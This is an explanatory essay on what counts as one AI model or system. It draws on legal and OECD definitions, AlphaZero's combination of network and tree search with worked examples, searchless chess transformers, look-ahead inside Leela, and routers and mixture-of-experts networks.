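# What counts as a single AI system: neural networks, search and connecting code

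## The parts of an AI program, and what "model" and "system" mean

Most artificial intelligence (AI) programs have several parts. A chatbot on a phone contains a large trained network that writes the text, ordinary code that takes in the user's message, filters that block some replies, and often other networks for pictures or speech. People call the whole program "an AI", in the singular, and the choice of word usually doesn't matter.

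What counts as one AI system sometimes matters a good deal. Forecasters on Metaculus estimate when a single unified system will pass a set of very different tests. Suppose four programs already exist, each able to pass a different one of four such tests, and a programmer could join them in an afternoon. If the joined program counts as one AI, the event has happened. If it doesn't, the event may be years away, even though the technology is the same. Regulators face a similar difficulty when a law puts one duty on the maker of a model and another on the company that builds a product around it.

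Whether an AI program is unified is a separate question from whether it is general. A program is unified if its parts work as one thing rather than merely sit side by side. It is general if it can handle tasks that its builders did not provide for, which is a large part of what people mean by artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. A chess program may be fully unified and still only play chess, while a collection of a hundred programs may cover a hundred tasks and fail at the next one. Judging either unity or generality requires a clear account of the parts.

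### Networks, search and the code that joins them

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. It takes in a text, an image or a board position as a list of numbers, multiplies and adds these through a series of layers, and outputs other numbers, such as a probability for each possible next word. Training sets the parameters. In the simplest case, a training program runs the network on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. The parameters usually stay fixed after training. Running the trained network on new input is called inference. A model consists of the trained parameters and the architecture, which is the exact layout of operations the numbers pass through.

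Search is a procedure that generates possible moves or answers, evaluates them and picks one. A chess program searches by trying a move, then the opponent's possible replies, then its own replies to those, and comparing the resulting positions. The search itself needs no training and can be written by hand in a modest amount of code.

Glue code is hand-written code that connects components and passes data between them. A router selects which of several models handles a request, and may be a hand-written rule or a small trained network. A scaffold is the code, prompts, tools and retry loops that engineers place around a model to improve its performance or turn it into an agent. An agent is a system that takes a series of actions towards a goal and uses the results of earlier ones. For example, a coding agent edits a file, runs the tests, reads the error message and edits again. The model inside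 it only turns inputs into outputs, while the scaffold runs the commands and feeds the results back to the model.

"An AI" can mean at least five things, and the number of AIs depends on which one is meant. Suppose a company devises one training method, trains one network with it, and runs ten thousand copies of that network at once to serve its customers. It puts the network behind a chat window and also inside a coding tool, and sells the two together under one brand. The company then has one algorithm, one trained model, ten thousand running copies, two systems and one product. If it switches to a new model next year but keeps the brand, its customers will say that the AI has improved, while an engineer will say that a different one has replaced it. Both are right, because the customers mean the product and the engineer means the model.

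### Four programs to test the words on

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that plays chess, shogi and Go, combines a neural network with a tree search. It is a clear example of a program whose parts do different jobs to produce one result.

The bundle is its opposite. A programmer takes a chess engine, a chatbot and an image generator, all made by other people, and writes a few lines around them:

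```
if the request is a chess position:
    answer = chess_engine(request)
else if the request is for a picture:
    answer = image_generator(request)
else:
    answer = chatbot(request)
show(answer)
```

The second condition takes more work to check than it appears to, because the program has to recognise a request for a picture. A list of keywords would do this crudely, and a small trained classifier would do it better. The three large models do not interact directly in either case.

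The OECD (2022), in its framework for classifying AI systems, describes the vast majority of those in real use as composites of interlinked models from different sources. The OECD, or Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, is an intergovernmental body whose definitions many AI laws borrow. Its example is Google Photos. When a user looks for photos by date, a human-designed lookup reads the date stored with each picture. When the user types "flowers", a trained model does the matching, though few users will notice that the mechanism is different.

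The next case is a single network trained to play chess, hold a conversation and draw pictures. It has one set of parameters and no conditional logic in front of it. A user might not be able to tell it from the bundle.

The last example is a team of agents. One agent splits a job into pieces, others carry out the pieces, and another checks the results. In *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, the OECD uses "agentic AI" only for systems like this, in which several co-ordinated agents divide up tasks and collaborate over long periods. An "AI agent" is one member of such a system. Under this usage, the team is one system, and each agent in it is also a system.

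*A Novel Compound AI Model for 6G Networks in 3D Continuum* (Gravara, Stanisic and Nastic, 2025) describes a "compound AI system" as a directed graph, with a point for each module and an arrow wherever one module's output serves as another's input. Its example is a program that tracks objects in video. A lightweight detector runs on a device near the camera, a stronger one runs in a data centre, a third module combines their findings, and an orchestrator decides which detector to use when. Arrows therefore lead from the orchestrator to the detectors, and from the detectors to the module that combines their findings. A graph of the bundle would have arrows from the if-statements to each of the three models, but none from one model to another.

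Gravara and colleagues also give the assembly a composition function, *y* = Φ(*x*), which takes any input *x* to the output *y* of the whole, and they require the output to match what one would expect from a single large model. Each of the four programs fits that description, because from outside it is one function from inputs to outputs. Outward behaviour alone therefore can't show how many AIs are at work, and someone has to look inside the program and decide which boundaries count.

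### Where the model ends

In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) make the fullest attempt to draw those boundaries. They wanted to know which legal obligations each company has when different companies make a model, modify it and build an application on it. They searched three academic databases for papers since 2012 in which a word such as "definition" or "taxonomy" appeared within four words of "AI model", "AI system" or a synonym. The search found 896 papers, and 37 remained after screening. They also reviewed by hand more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, mostly from the European Union, the United States and China.

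Sun and colleagues collected 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms, and 43 of "AI model" and related terms. These totals are rough because they did not remove definitions that turned up in both searches, many later definitions paraphrase earlier ones, and the academic search covered only English. Still, the nearly two-to-one ratio fits the history they describe, in which regulators wrote mostly about systems and left "model" to mean whatever was inside them.

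One proposal for present-day AI defines a model as "trained parameters and their architecture", where architecture means the full specification needed to run the parameters. It defines a system as at least one model, an interface that takes inputs from an environment and returns outputs to it, and the configuration that connects these to any other components.

They reached the first definition by testing the parts of a chatbot against three criteria drawn from the OECD's 2024 description of a model: the element is a core component that the system needs for inference, its parameters change during training, and they usually stay fixed after release. They then simplified the criteria to two, so that an element belongs to the model if it is a component of the system and consists of trained parameters. Architecture has to be added separately, because a list of numbers cannot compute anything until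 something specifies what to do with them.

| Element | What it is | Part of the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers that training sets | Yes |
| System prompt | Standing instructions that the developer places before the user's message | No |
| Retrieval database | Documents that the program looks up while answering | No |
| Temperature | A setting for how much chance enters the choice of each word | No |
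| Input and output filters | Checks that block or change text on its way in or out | In some cases, if they contain trained parameters |
| Adapter | A small set of extra trained parameters attached to a frozen model | Yes |

The model also does not include the user's message or the intermediate results that the network computes while producing an answer, because both disappear when the work is done.

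Most of these classifications match the way engineers talk, but filters are harder to place. Sun and colleagues allow that a filter with trained parameters may belong to the model, but when they discuss European law, they class output filters as components of the system, outside the model. A trained filter that can judge a text by itself looks more like a second, smaller model, and their rule for counting models, which comes next, also suggests this.

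The boundary between model and system has already mattered in court. In September 2025, a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app built on another company's language model, of producing obscene material for profit. The developers argued that the ability to write sexual content was inherent in the model. The court looked instead at what they had added, including changes to the system prompt and how they had set the safety constraints. Sun and colleagues reach the same result with their definitions, because the developers had changed the system's behaviour without changing the model.

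### Counting models

When a program contains several trained parts, we need a way to tell whether they are one model or several. Under the rule proposed by Sun and colleagues, trained parts belong to the same model when they work together to produce a single inference and none of them can perform that inference alone. An adapter clearly counts as part of the model beneath it, because it only adjusts that model's parameters and is useless without them. A mixture-of-experts network, in which an internal router sends each piece of text to a few of many specialised sub-networks, also clearly counts as one model.

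The OECD uses "ensemble" for a collection of models that work in parallel on one task or decision, usually to improve accuracy. Each model could have produced an answer by itself, so an ensemble is several models, however tightly the program combines their answers.

The phrase "single inference" is ambiguous. A language model writes a reply one word or fragment at a time and runs its whole network for each, so an inference could be one run of the network or the entire reply. Sun and colleagues do not specify which. The choice makes no difference for a lone network, but it does for a program in which one network turns a photograph into a written description and a second answers questions from the description. If an inference is one run, each network completes its own, so the program counts as two models. If it is the entire reply, the program counts as one model, because neither network could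 answer a question about the photograph without the other. Both readings give the same count for the two cases Sun and colleagues had in mind, the adapter and the mixture-of-experts network.

The rule gives a clear count for most of the four programs. AlphaZero playing chess contains one model, because its search has no trained parameters and is therefore part of the system only. The bundle contains three models if its chess engine includes a neural network, plus a fourth if a trained classifier sorts the requests. The network trained on everything is one model, no matter how many tasks it covers. A team of ten agents may be ten models or ten running copies of one model, depending on whether the agents share their weights.

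Counting systems is much less informative, because all four programs qualify as one system. Each has an interface and some configuration that joins its parts. A dozen lines of if-statements are enough configuration, so the bundle qualifies as readily as AlphaZero. Sun and colleagues also accept that part of a system may itself be a system. The chatbot inside the bundle, with its own interface, is one example, so the number of systems in the bundle depends on how far one chooses to divide it. That is acceptable in a definition made for allocating legal duties, where the point is to find a responsible company, but it means that a forecaster can't rely on the words "a single system" to exclude bundles.

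Sun and colleagues deliberately limit their operational definitions to current neural networks, especially large language models, and expect their framework to stay usable for at least five to ten years. An older chess engine, which scores positions with a formula its programmers wrote by hand, has no trained parameters. Under the operational definitions, it contains no model and so is not an AI system, though it was a textbook example of AI for decades. For such cases they offer looser definitions, in which a model is the reasoning or knowledge core of a system, and a system is a machine that makes inferences from an environment and influences it. They leave other questions open, including whether the tools an agent uses are part of the agent's system.

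### How "model" changed its meaning

The word "model" causes trouble partly because it used to mean something else. In *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig that the OECD drew on, a model is an agent's knowledge of how the world works. The agent uses it to predict what an action would lead to, and another part of the program chooses the action. The OECD still used "model" in this sense in 2019. According to Sun and colleagues, it defined a model as an "actionable representation" of all or part of the system's surroundings, and used a separate term, "operational logic", for the part that turns inputs into recommendations or decisions.

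The 2022 framework repeated the older definition in its text. *What do AI systems and cows have in common?*, an OECD article from the same year that explains the framework, likewise calls the model "the computational representation of the AI system's external environment". But in the framework's diagram, the box that had held the operational logic was now labeled "AI model". Sun and colleagues think this confusingly merged two distinct ideas. The diagram supports their view better than the text does, because the text still listed the model and the process of using it as separate items. The OECD acknowledged simplifying only the boxes for perceiving and acting.

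By 2024 the OECD had changed its text to describe a model as "a core component of an AI system used to make inferences from inputs". The text acknowledges that the word has other interpretations, and adds that builders typically make a system by combining one or more models. Under this wording, a network that maps situations to actions is a model, whether or not it represents anything.

The OECD had little choice but to follow common usage. Language models got their name because the first ones modelled language, in the sense that they predicted which words tend to follow which. Developers now also train them to be helpful and inoffensive, which makes them resemble the text they learned from less closely, but people still call them models. In AlphaZero, the two senses of "model" refer to different parts of the program. The rules of chess, which the program uses to work out what position a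 move leads to, are the clearest case of a model in the 2019 sense, while the model in the 2024 sense is the trained network.

### Models and systems in law

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, copies the OECD's definition of an AI system almost word for word. It gives less detail on models. Under Recital 97, in the Act's explanatory preamble, models are essential components of AI systems but "do not constitute AI systems on their own". They need further components, such as a user interface, to become systems. The distinction is easy to understand, since a file of weights on a disk does nothing until a program feeds it input and passes on the output. Sun and colleagues agree with the Act, but they cite work by Sharkey and others who hold that a model can be a system with no other parts.

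In its published answers to questions about the Act, the European Commission says that an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and will count as a system, because it usually has some form of interface. The Commission also lists search methods and expert systems among AI techniques, so a system in European law does not need trained parameters, whereas the operational definition of Sun and colleagues requires them.

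Companies have also shifted from "model" to "system" in naming their own documents. OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 in 2020, describing the model and its limits, and has issued "system cards" since GPT-4 in 2023. Anthropic made the same change between Claude 3.5 and Claude 3.7. Sun and colleagues connect the new name with what the companies now release, which includes filters, system prompts and other components besides the weights. However, the names don't reliably show what a document covers. Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 3 Pro also describes product-level safety filtering.

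Newer official guidance in Europe still does not define a model. The Act defines a "general-purpose AI model" as an AI model with significant generality that can perform a wide range of distinct tasks, but it does not define "AI model" itself. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI models do not define the term either, as Sun and colleagues point out. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* lists later guidance up to July 2026, including documents on high-risk systems and transparency but none on what a model is. The OECD's *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (2026) maps agents onto the definition of a system.

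The Commission has a rule for when two versions are the same model. Every version that descends from one large pre-training run (the long first stage of training) counts as one model, as long as the same provider does the later work. A release with a new name and much better scores may therefore still be the old model in law. If another company modifies the model, it becomes the provider of the modified model only when the change is significant. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. The Commission acknowledges that it chose to define a model by its pre-training run for legal certainty, because nobody can yet say well which changes make a new model. The rule applies to successive versions of a model and doesn't settle whether two networks running side by side are one.

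California's definition of a model differs from all the others because it is, apart from small changes, the OECD's definition of a system. It appears in SB 53, the state's law on the most advanced models, which took effect in January 2026. As the National Law Review quotes the law, an "AI model" is "an engineered or machine-based system" with more or less autonomy, which works out from its input how to produce outputs that can affect physical or virtual surroundings. A California State Assembly committee's analysis of the bill, written while it was still under debate, defined the term with the same opening words. Read literally, the definition lets a "model" include the interface, the filters and the router, so the bundle could count as one AI model in California but three under Sun and colleagues' definition.

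## A network joined to a search: AlphaZero

Under the definitions of Sun and colleagues, AlphaZero's network is the model and its tree search is part of the surrounding system. But they wrote those definitions with chatbots in mind, and AlphaZero's network and search depend on each other far more than a chatbot and its filters do.

AlphaZero was the third in a line of programs from Google DeepMind. The first, AlphaGo, learned partly from human games. It beat the European Go champion Fan Hui in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016. AlphaGo Zero, announced in October 2017 (Google DeepMind, 2017), learned only by playing against itself, and won 100 games to 0 against the version that had beaten Lee. Two months later, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) applied nearly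 the same method, under the name AlphaZero, to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. The AlphaGo Zero paper, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues), gives the fullest account of the search.

### What the network computes

The network takes in a position and returns two things:

```
(p, v) = f_θ(s)
```

Here *s* is the position, θ stands for all the network's parameters, and *f* is the function they define. The first output, **p**, is a list of probabilities, one for each move. The second, *v*, is a number between −1 and 1 that estimates the result for the player whose turn it is, where −1 is a loss, 0 a draw and 1 a win. People often call **p** the policy output and *v* the value output.

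A program could stop there and play the most probable move. AlphaZero uses the two outputs to guide a search instead.

### How the search chooses what to look at

The search builds a tree. Its root is the position on the board, each branch is a legal move, and each branch leads to the position that the move would produce. The program doesn't fill in the tree evenly. It runs a fixed number of simulations, 800 for each move when AlphaZero was training, and every simulation follows one path down from the root until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree. At each position on the way, the program takes the move *a* with the largest value of

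```
Q(s, a) + U(s, a)

where  U(s, a) = c_puct × P(s, a) × √(Σ_b N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))
```

- *P*(*s*, *a*) is the probability that the network gave to move *a* in position *s*.
- *N*(*s*, *a*) is the number of earlier simulations that took this move from this position.
- Σ_b *N*(*s*, *b*) is the same count added up over every move *b* available there.
- *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the average of the network's evaluations of all the positions that those simulations reached.
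- *c*_puct is a constant that sets how much the program explores.

*Q* favours moves that have turned out well so far. *U* favours moves that the network rates highly and the search has hardly tried, and it shrinks as the visits mount up. Suppose that the program has run 100 simulations from a position with three legal moves, and that *c*_puct is 1. The square root of 100 is 10, which gives these scores:

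| Move | *P* | *N* | *Q* | *U* | *Q* + *U* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 59 | 0.20 | 0.60 × 10 / 60 = 0.100 | 0.300 |
| B | 0.30 | 29 | 0.15 | 0.30 × 10 / 30 = 0.100 | 0.250 |
| C | 0.10 | 12 | 0.25 | 0.10 × 10 / 13 = 0.077 | 0.327 |

The next simulation takes move C. The network gave it only a 10% chance, but the positions after it have scored better than those after A. The program applies the same rule further down until it reaches a new position. The network evaluates that position once, producing both a value and the *P* figures for the next set of branches.

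Now suppose the opponent has a strong reply to C, and the new position is worth −0.40 to the player choosing at the root. The program updates every branch along the path. C now has 13 visits, and its average falls from 0.25 to (12 × 0.25 − 0.40) / 13 = 0.20. Its total score drops to about 0.27, so the next simulation starts with A. When the simulations run out, the program plays the move with the most visits, which here is also A.

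The search is called Monte Carlo tree search, after the casino, because older programs evaluated a position by playing semi-random games from it to the end. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero use the network's value estimate instead, so some researchers think the name no longer fits. The search needs the rules of the game, which the programmers supplied, to work out which moves are legal, what position each one leads to, and whether the game is over.

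### How the search trains the network

The network starts with random parameters, and the program plays both sides of millions of games, running a search before every move. It records three things for each position: the position itself, the share of visits that each move received, and the eventual result. Training then adjusts the parameters to reduce this quantity, called the loss:

```
l = (z − v)² − Σ_a π_a log p_a + c‖θ‖²
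```

The first term is the squared difference between the game's result *z* and the network's estimate *v*. The second compares the network's probabilities *p* with π, the visit shares from the search, and is smallest when the two match. The last term penalises large parameters, which keeps the network from fitting chance patterns in its data. Its constant *c* is unrelated to *c*_puct.

In the example, moves A, B and C have 59, 29 and 13 visits after 101 simulations. These are shares of 58%, 29% and 13%, compared with the network's original probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. Training on this position would raise the network's probability for C a little and lower its probability for A. If the network had estimated the position's value at 0.20 and the player then won, the squared error would be 0.64, and training would raise the estimate.

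The updated network then guides the next round of searches, which produce better games and better targets. The network's evaluations are worthless at first, but the rules give a true result for every finished game and every simulation that reaches checkmate, which keeps the loop from drifting into nonsense. The program also adds random noise to the probabilities at the root, so that it sometimes tries moves to which the network gives a low probability.

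### What each part contributes

Silver and colleagues tested the AlphaGo Zero network without its search, as a player that always chose the most probable move. In their tournament this player rated 3,055 on the Elo scale, and the full program rated 5,185. An Elo gap translates into an expected score, counting a win as 1 and a draw as half:

```
expected score of the weaker player = 1 / (1 + 10^(gap / 400))
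```

A gap of 200 points gives the stronger player about three quarters of the points, and *Truth From Zero?* (2017), a blog post on AlphaZero, notes that this holds for any game. The gap of 2,130 gives the bare network an expected score of about 0.000005, or five points in a million games. (The paper prints the formula with *e* in place of 10. That version would give the stronger player only 62% at a gap of 200, and the same paper puts the figure at 75%.)

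No tournament could measure odds like that, so the figure means little more than "practically never". Even without search, the network rated only 89 points below the AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui, which ran a search on 176 graphics processors. With that gap, the network could expect about 37% of the points against that program. Search also depends on a good evaluator. Before AlphaGo, Go programs that combined tree search with hand-made rules of thumb had reached only strong amateur level.

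Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) give a cleaner breakdown for chess in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. They ran a tournament that included three forms of AlphaZero and three of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's design.

| Program | Policy output only | Value output only | With 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
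| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

By the same formula, AlphaZero's policy output alone would score about 2% against the full program, and its value output alone about 6%. These ratings are not on the same scale as the Go ratings. The middle column also includes a little search, because the value output only gives a number for a position. To choose a move, the program has to try every legal move and compare the resulting positions, which is a search one move deep.

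The search produced the targets that trained the network, so it also contributed to the bare policy's 1,777 points. The differences therefore don't separate the search's contribution from the network's.

### One algorithm, three networks

Silver and colleagues trained "a separate instance" of AlphaZero for each of three games, each from random parameters, and the networks differ in shape. Writers still usually describe AlphaZero as one AI that mastered all three games.

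| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input planes (grids that describe the position) | 119 | 362 | 17 |
| Moves that the output can express | 4,672 | 11,259 | 362 |
| Self-play games | 44 million | 24 million | 21 million |
| Training time | 9 hours | 12 hours | 34 hours |

The chess network cannot accept a shogi board as input, so AlphaZero was three models, each inside its own system. A single program that played all three games would need a few lines of code to pick the right network, which would make it a small bundle.

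The three trained players share the training algorithm, the general design of the network and the search, with the same settings except for the amount of noise. *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning and games, credits AlphaZero with being the first to show that a program can be "general *and* strong". That is true of the method, but each trained player can play only one game.

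The 2016 version of AlphaGo was less unified than its successors, even within Go. It had a policy network that gave move probabilities, a separate value network that evaluated positions, and a third, fast policy that played games out to the end. Under the single-inference rule these are three models, because each completes its own calculation. There is still more than one model if an "inference" means the whole choice of a move, because the policy network can choose a move by itself, though a worse one.

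AlphaGo Zero merged the first two networks and dropped the third. One large stack of layers feeds two small output sections, called heads, and a single run produces both the probabilities and the value. Under the rule, this is one model, even though the value head can be removed and researchers study "the policy network" of such programs by itself. Neither head can compute anything without the shared layers, and training for both jobs changes what those layers contain.

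Silver and colleagues measured the effect of the merger by training separate and combined policy and value networks on the same set of games and attaching each version to the same search. The combined network was slightly worse at predicting moves but better at predicting results, and it raised playing strength by around 600 Elo points, enough for an expected score of about 97% against the separate version. Part of the gain came from more efficient computation, but they attribute more of it to the shared layers, which had to form a representation that served both purposes. In this case, the difference between one model and two affected performance and was not just a matter of how the models are counted.

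### Is the search a separate part?

The same experiment suggests that the search is a separate part. Four differently built networks ran with the same unchanged search, and AlphaZero's search carried over from Go to chess and shogi once it had the new rules. An engineer can remove the search, run it for longer or attach it to another network, and the network can play without it. During play, then, the network and the search are separable in the way that an engine and a gearbox are.

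The network and the search are much harder to separate in training, because without the search the policy output has nothing to imitate. *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hamrick et al., 2020) examined this with MuZero, AlphaZero's successor. It found that planning helped most during learning, and that looking only two steps ahead gave surprisingly strong play even in Go.

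MuZero also moves the boundary between the network and the search. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaZero and MuZero*, MuZero matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi without being told the rules, and also learned a range of Atari video games. AlphaZero's search applies the rules to find where a move leads, while MuZero's uses a trained network that takes an internal summary of the position and a move, and predicts the next summary. The network also predicts how good the position is, which action is best and how good the last action was. MuZero's knowledge of how the game works is therefore in its trained parameters, so the older and newer senses of "model", which refer to different parts of AlphaZero, refer to the same part of MuZero. The procedure that grows the tree and counts the visits is still hand-written.

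### Chess without a search

Ruoss and colleagues wanted to know how much of a search's work a network could learn to do. They took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16, the strongest chess program of the time, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. These estimates, about 15 billion in all, would have taken one processor more than 24 years to compute. They then trained a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, to predict the estimates. To play, their program runs the network on each legal move and picks the move with the highest predicted chance of winning, without examining any of the opponent's replies.

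The largest version, with 270 million parameters, reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It solved 95.4% of a set of chess puzzles, while AlphaZero with search solved 95.6%. Memorization can't explain this, because nearly every game soon reaches positions that aren't in the training data. In the paper's own tournament, however, the model was rated 2,299, behind AlphaZero with search at 2,470 and well behind the version of Stockfish that had supplied the labels, at 2,711. The model was also about ten times the size of AlphaZero's network.

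The phrase "without search" needs two qualifications. First, all the labels came from Stockfish's search, so the searching happened before the training instead of during the game. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), by the Leela team, describes the project as distilling a search algorithm into a network. Second, the program that played on Lichess did use Stockfish in some positions. When it was overwhelmingly ahead, the network rated many moves as equally winning and drifted between plans, sometimes throwing away the win. Ruoss and colleagues therefore added a few lines of connecting code that consulted Stockfish and played its choice whenever the top five moves all scored above 99%.

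Later networks confirm the main finding. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) trained a similar player on the newer Stockfish 17. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that a recent Leela network plays at grandmaster strength using only its policy output, and that it won all five games against a human player rated above 2,100. The Leela network's training still followed AlphaZero's method, which uses a tree search.

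### Look-ahead inside the network

A network that plays this well in one pass might just recognise patterns, or it might have learned to look ahead internally. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, found that Leela's policy network does look ahead, at least in some positions. They selected 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network did not, so that recognising simple patterns was unlikely to be enough to solve them.

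Leela keeps a separate set of internal numbers for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can test where it stores information. They altered each puzzle slightly, so that the best move changed, and ran the network on both versions. Then they copied the numbers for one square, at one layer, from the altered run into the original run. If the output changed a lot, the network had been using information stored at that square. The square where the player's *following* move would land had a large effect. Overwriting it in a middle layer reduced the odds of the right answer by up to the equivalent of a fall in probability from 50% to 13%. Only the altered square and the destination of the immediate move had effects of similar or greater size.

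They also found a component that carries information from the later move's square back to the first move's square, and disabling a single number in it could spoil the answer. A simple classifier that read the network's internal numbers could predict the player's following move with 92% accuracy. Jenner and colleagues deliberately chose sharp tactical puzzles, and they claim only that look-ahead exists in such positions. Leela may well play quiet positions by recognizing patterns.

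A follow-up, *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025), found evidence of look-ahead as far as the seventh move, counting both sides' turns, though the signal is faint by then. Cruz also tested 609 puzzles with an alternative line of play. Damaging the information about one line often led the network to choose the other, as one would expect if it had considered both. The mechanism varied considerably with the type of position, so it looks more like a collection of partial search procedures than a general one.

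Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, show what the hand-written search still adds. They recorded the move Leela would play if its calculation stopped at each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, an intermediate layer had the right move but the final output did not. The internal look-ahead was working normally in these positions, but the last layers shifted towards safer moves, and 87% of the lost solutions involved a sacrifice. When the researchers adjusted the network's internal numbers to counter this shift, it recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions.

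The study also found that in 97% of the failures, the network's own value output rated the position after the right move above the position after the move it chose. When the researchers ran the search from Leela's training on these puzzles, it gave the right move 93% of its visits on average. The network could recognise the better position when given it, but a single pass takes only the current position as input. The search tries moves and evaluates the resulting positions, so it remains a distinct part of the system even though the network has learned to do some of the same work.

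### The argument over hybrids

In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected to the claim that these programs had started "tabula rasa", as a blank slate. The tree search was not learned through self-play. People had written it before training began, drawing on a long tradition of game programming. Marcus therefore saw AlphaZero as a hybrid of a neural network and older, symbolic AI, in which programmers write explicit procedures for manipulating symbols. He took its success as evidence that AI needs built-in structure as well as learning.

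There is little to dispute about the facts. Silver and colleagues list the knowledge of the games that they built in, including the rules, the grid-shaped input and the typical number of legal moves. They leave out the search because it contains no knowledge about any particular game. They were counting only built-in knowledge of chess, so by their measure AlphaZero started close to a blank slate. Marcus was counting everything the program had not learned, including the search, and by that measure a good deal was built in.

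In 2025 Marcus extended the argument to language models that write and run code. OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4 did better on some tests when they could use a Python interpreter, which runs Python code. An interpreter follows explicit rules and does not learn, so Marcus also counted these products as neurosymbolic, meaning that they combine neural networks with symbolic procedures. By that reasoning, the coding agents of 2026 are all hybrids too, because they use compilers and test suites.

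One reply is that larger networks will make the hand-written part unnecessary, because the tree search only catches occasional blunders that a bigger network with more training would not make. The searchless chess players partly support this, since they reached a level that once required a search. But the best ones learned from a search, and none of the comparisons here shows a bare network matching the same network with a search. Stockfish now combines the two approaches, using a small neural network to evaluate positions inside its classical search. The evidence supports Marcus on what the strongest chess programs contain, but it doesn't establish that every capable AI must be built the same way.

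Another reply is that nobody programmed the look-ahead inside Leela, a procedure for examining future moves. If "symbolic" means hand-written, Leela's look-ahead doesn't count. If it means working through possibilities step by step, a trained network can do it to some extent, and the distinction between the two kinds of AI no longer matches the distinction between network and code.

Another difficulty with the extension to language models is that control runs the other way. In AlphaZero, the hand-written search selects which positions to examine and calls the network thousands of times to evaluate them. When a language model uses an interpreter, the model determines whether to run code and writes the program. The interpreter only executes it, supplying reliable arithmetic but no strategy for the problem. A closer parallel to AlphaZero is the training of reasoning models, which are language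 models that write out long chains of steps before they answer. Sandmann and colleagues point out that such a model guides a search through possible chains of thought, and that training then feeds the successful chains back into it. This is the same loop as AlphaZero's, but with much less hand-written search.

The chess version of AlphaZero is one system containing one model, whether or not it is called a hybrid. The label matters more for predicting where improvements will come from. People who think the search is essential will expect progress from new combinations of parts, while those who think networks will take over its function will expect it from larger networks and more training.

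The distinction between a network and a system also matters to anyone writing a rule or a forecasting question. "A single neural network that beats the world champion at Go" excludes AlphaGo Zero as it actually played, while "a single system" includes it. Rules that apply only to models can similarly miss gains from search. Going from no search to 400 simulations raises AlphaZero's chess policy by almost 700 points without changing the model file.

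## Several networks joined by a router or by if-statements

AlphaZero has one trained network, and everything else in it is hand-written. Most commercial AI products contain several trained networks, connected by anything from a few if-statements to a trained router. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) calls the version of GPT-5 that launched in August 2025 "a unified system", although it contained two main language models, a smaller version of each, and a router. The bundle of a chess engine, a chatbot and an image generator also has several models behind a switch, but few people would call it unified. Any real difference between the two must lie in how their parts work together.

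### Five tests of unity

The single-inference rule counts the models but doesn't measure how closely they are joined. Five tests do, and a "yes" on any of them is evidence that the assembly is a single system.

- Dependence: does each part need the others to do its job? A speech recogniser transcribes speech perfectly well with no chatbot attached, while one layer of a neural network is useless without the rest.
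- Joint training: did one training process adjust the parts together, aiming at the result of the whole? If so, each part may have come to rely on the peculiarities of the others.
- Sharing: do the parts use the same memory or the same internal numbers? The alternative is that they only exchange finished messages, such as text. This test measures how much of what one part has worked out is available to another.
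- Joint tasks: can the whole do something that needs two parts' abilities at the same moment? Telling whether a spoken "well done" is sincere takes both the words and the tone of voice. Anyone can run this test without opening the program.
- Swapping: does the whole break if an engineer replaces one part with another of the same kind? This measures how specific the fit between the parts is.

### A router inside one network

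A mixture-of-experts network has a router too, but a very different one from GPT-5's. Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and carry a long list of numbers for each token from layer to layer. In a mixture-of-experts layer, part of the calculation is split among many alternative sub-networks, called experts. A small trained router scores the experts for each token, the layer runs only the few with the highest scores, and it adds up their outputs:

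```
y = Σ g_i × E_i(x)     (summed over the k experts with the highest scores)
```

Here *x* is the list of numbers for the token, *E_i*(*x*) is the output of expert *i*, and *g_i* is the weight the router gives it. Suppose a layer has four experts with scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, and runs the top two. A common way to turn those two scores into weights is to raise *e* to each score and divide by the sum of the two results, which gives *e*² / (*e*² + *e*) = 0.73 for the first expert and 0.27 for the second. The weights are part of the calculation, so training adjusts the router and the experts together. If the first expert's contribution made a prediction worse, training changes that expert and also lowers its score for similar tokens.

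The model studied in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (2026) runs 8 of 128 experts for each token, which allows about 1.4 trillion different selections. A network with 40 such layers would make 20,000 selections during a 500-token reply.

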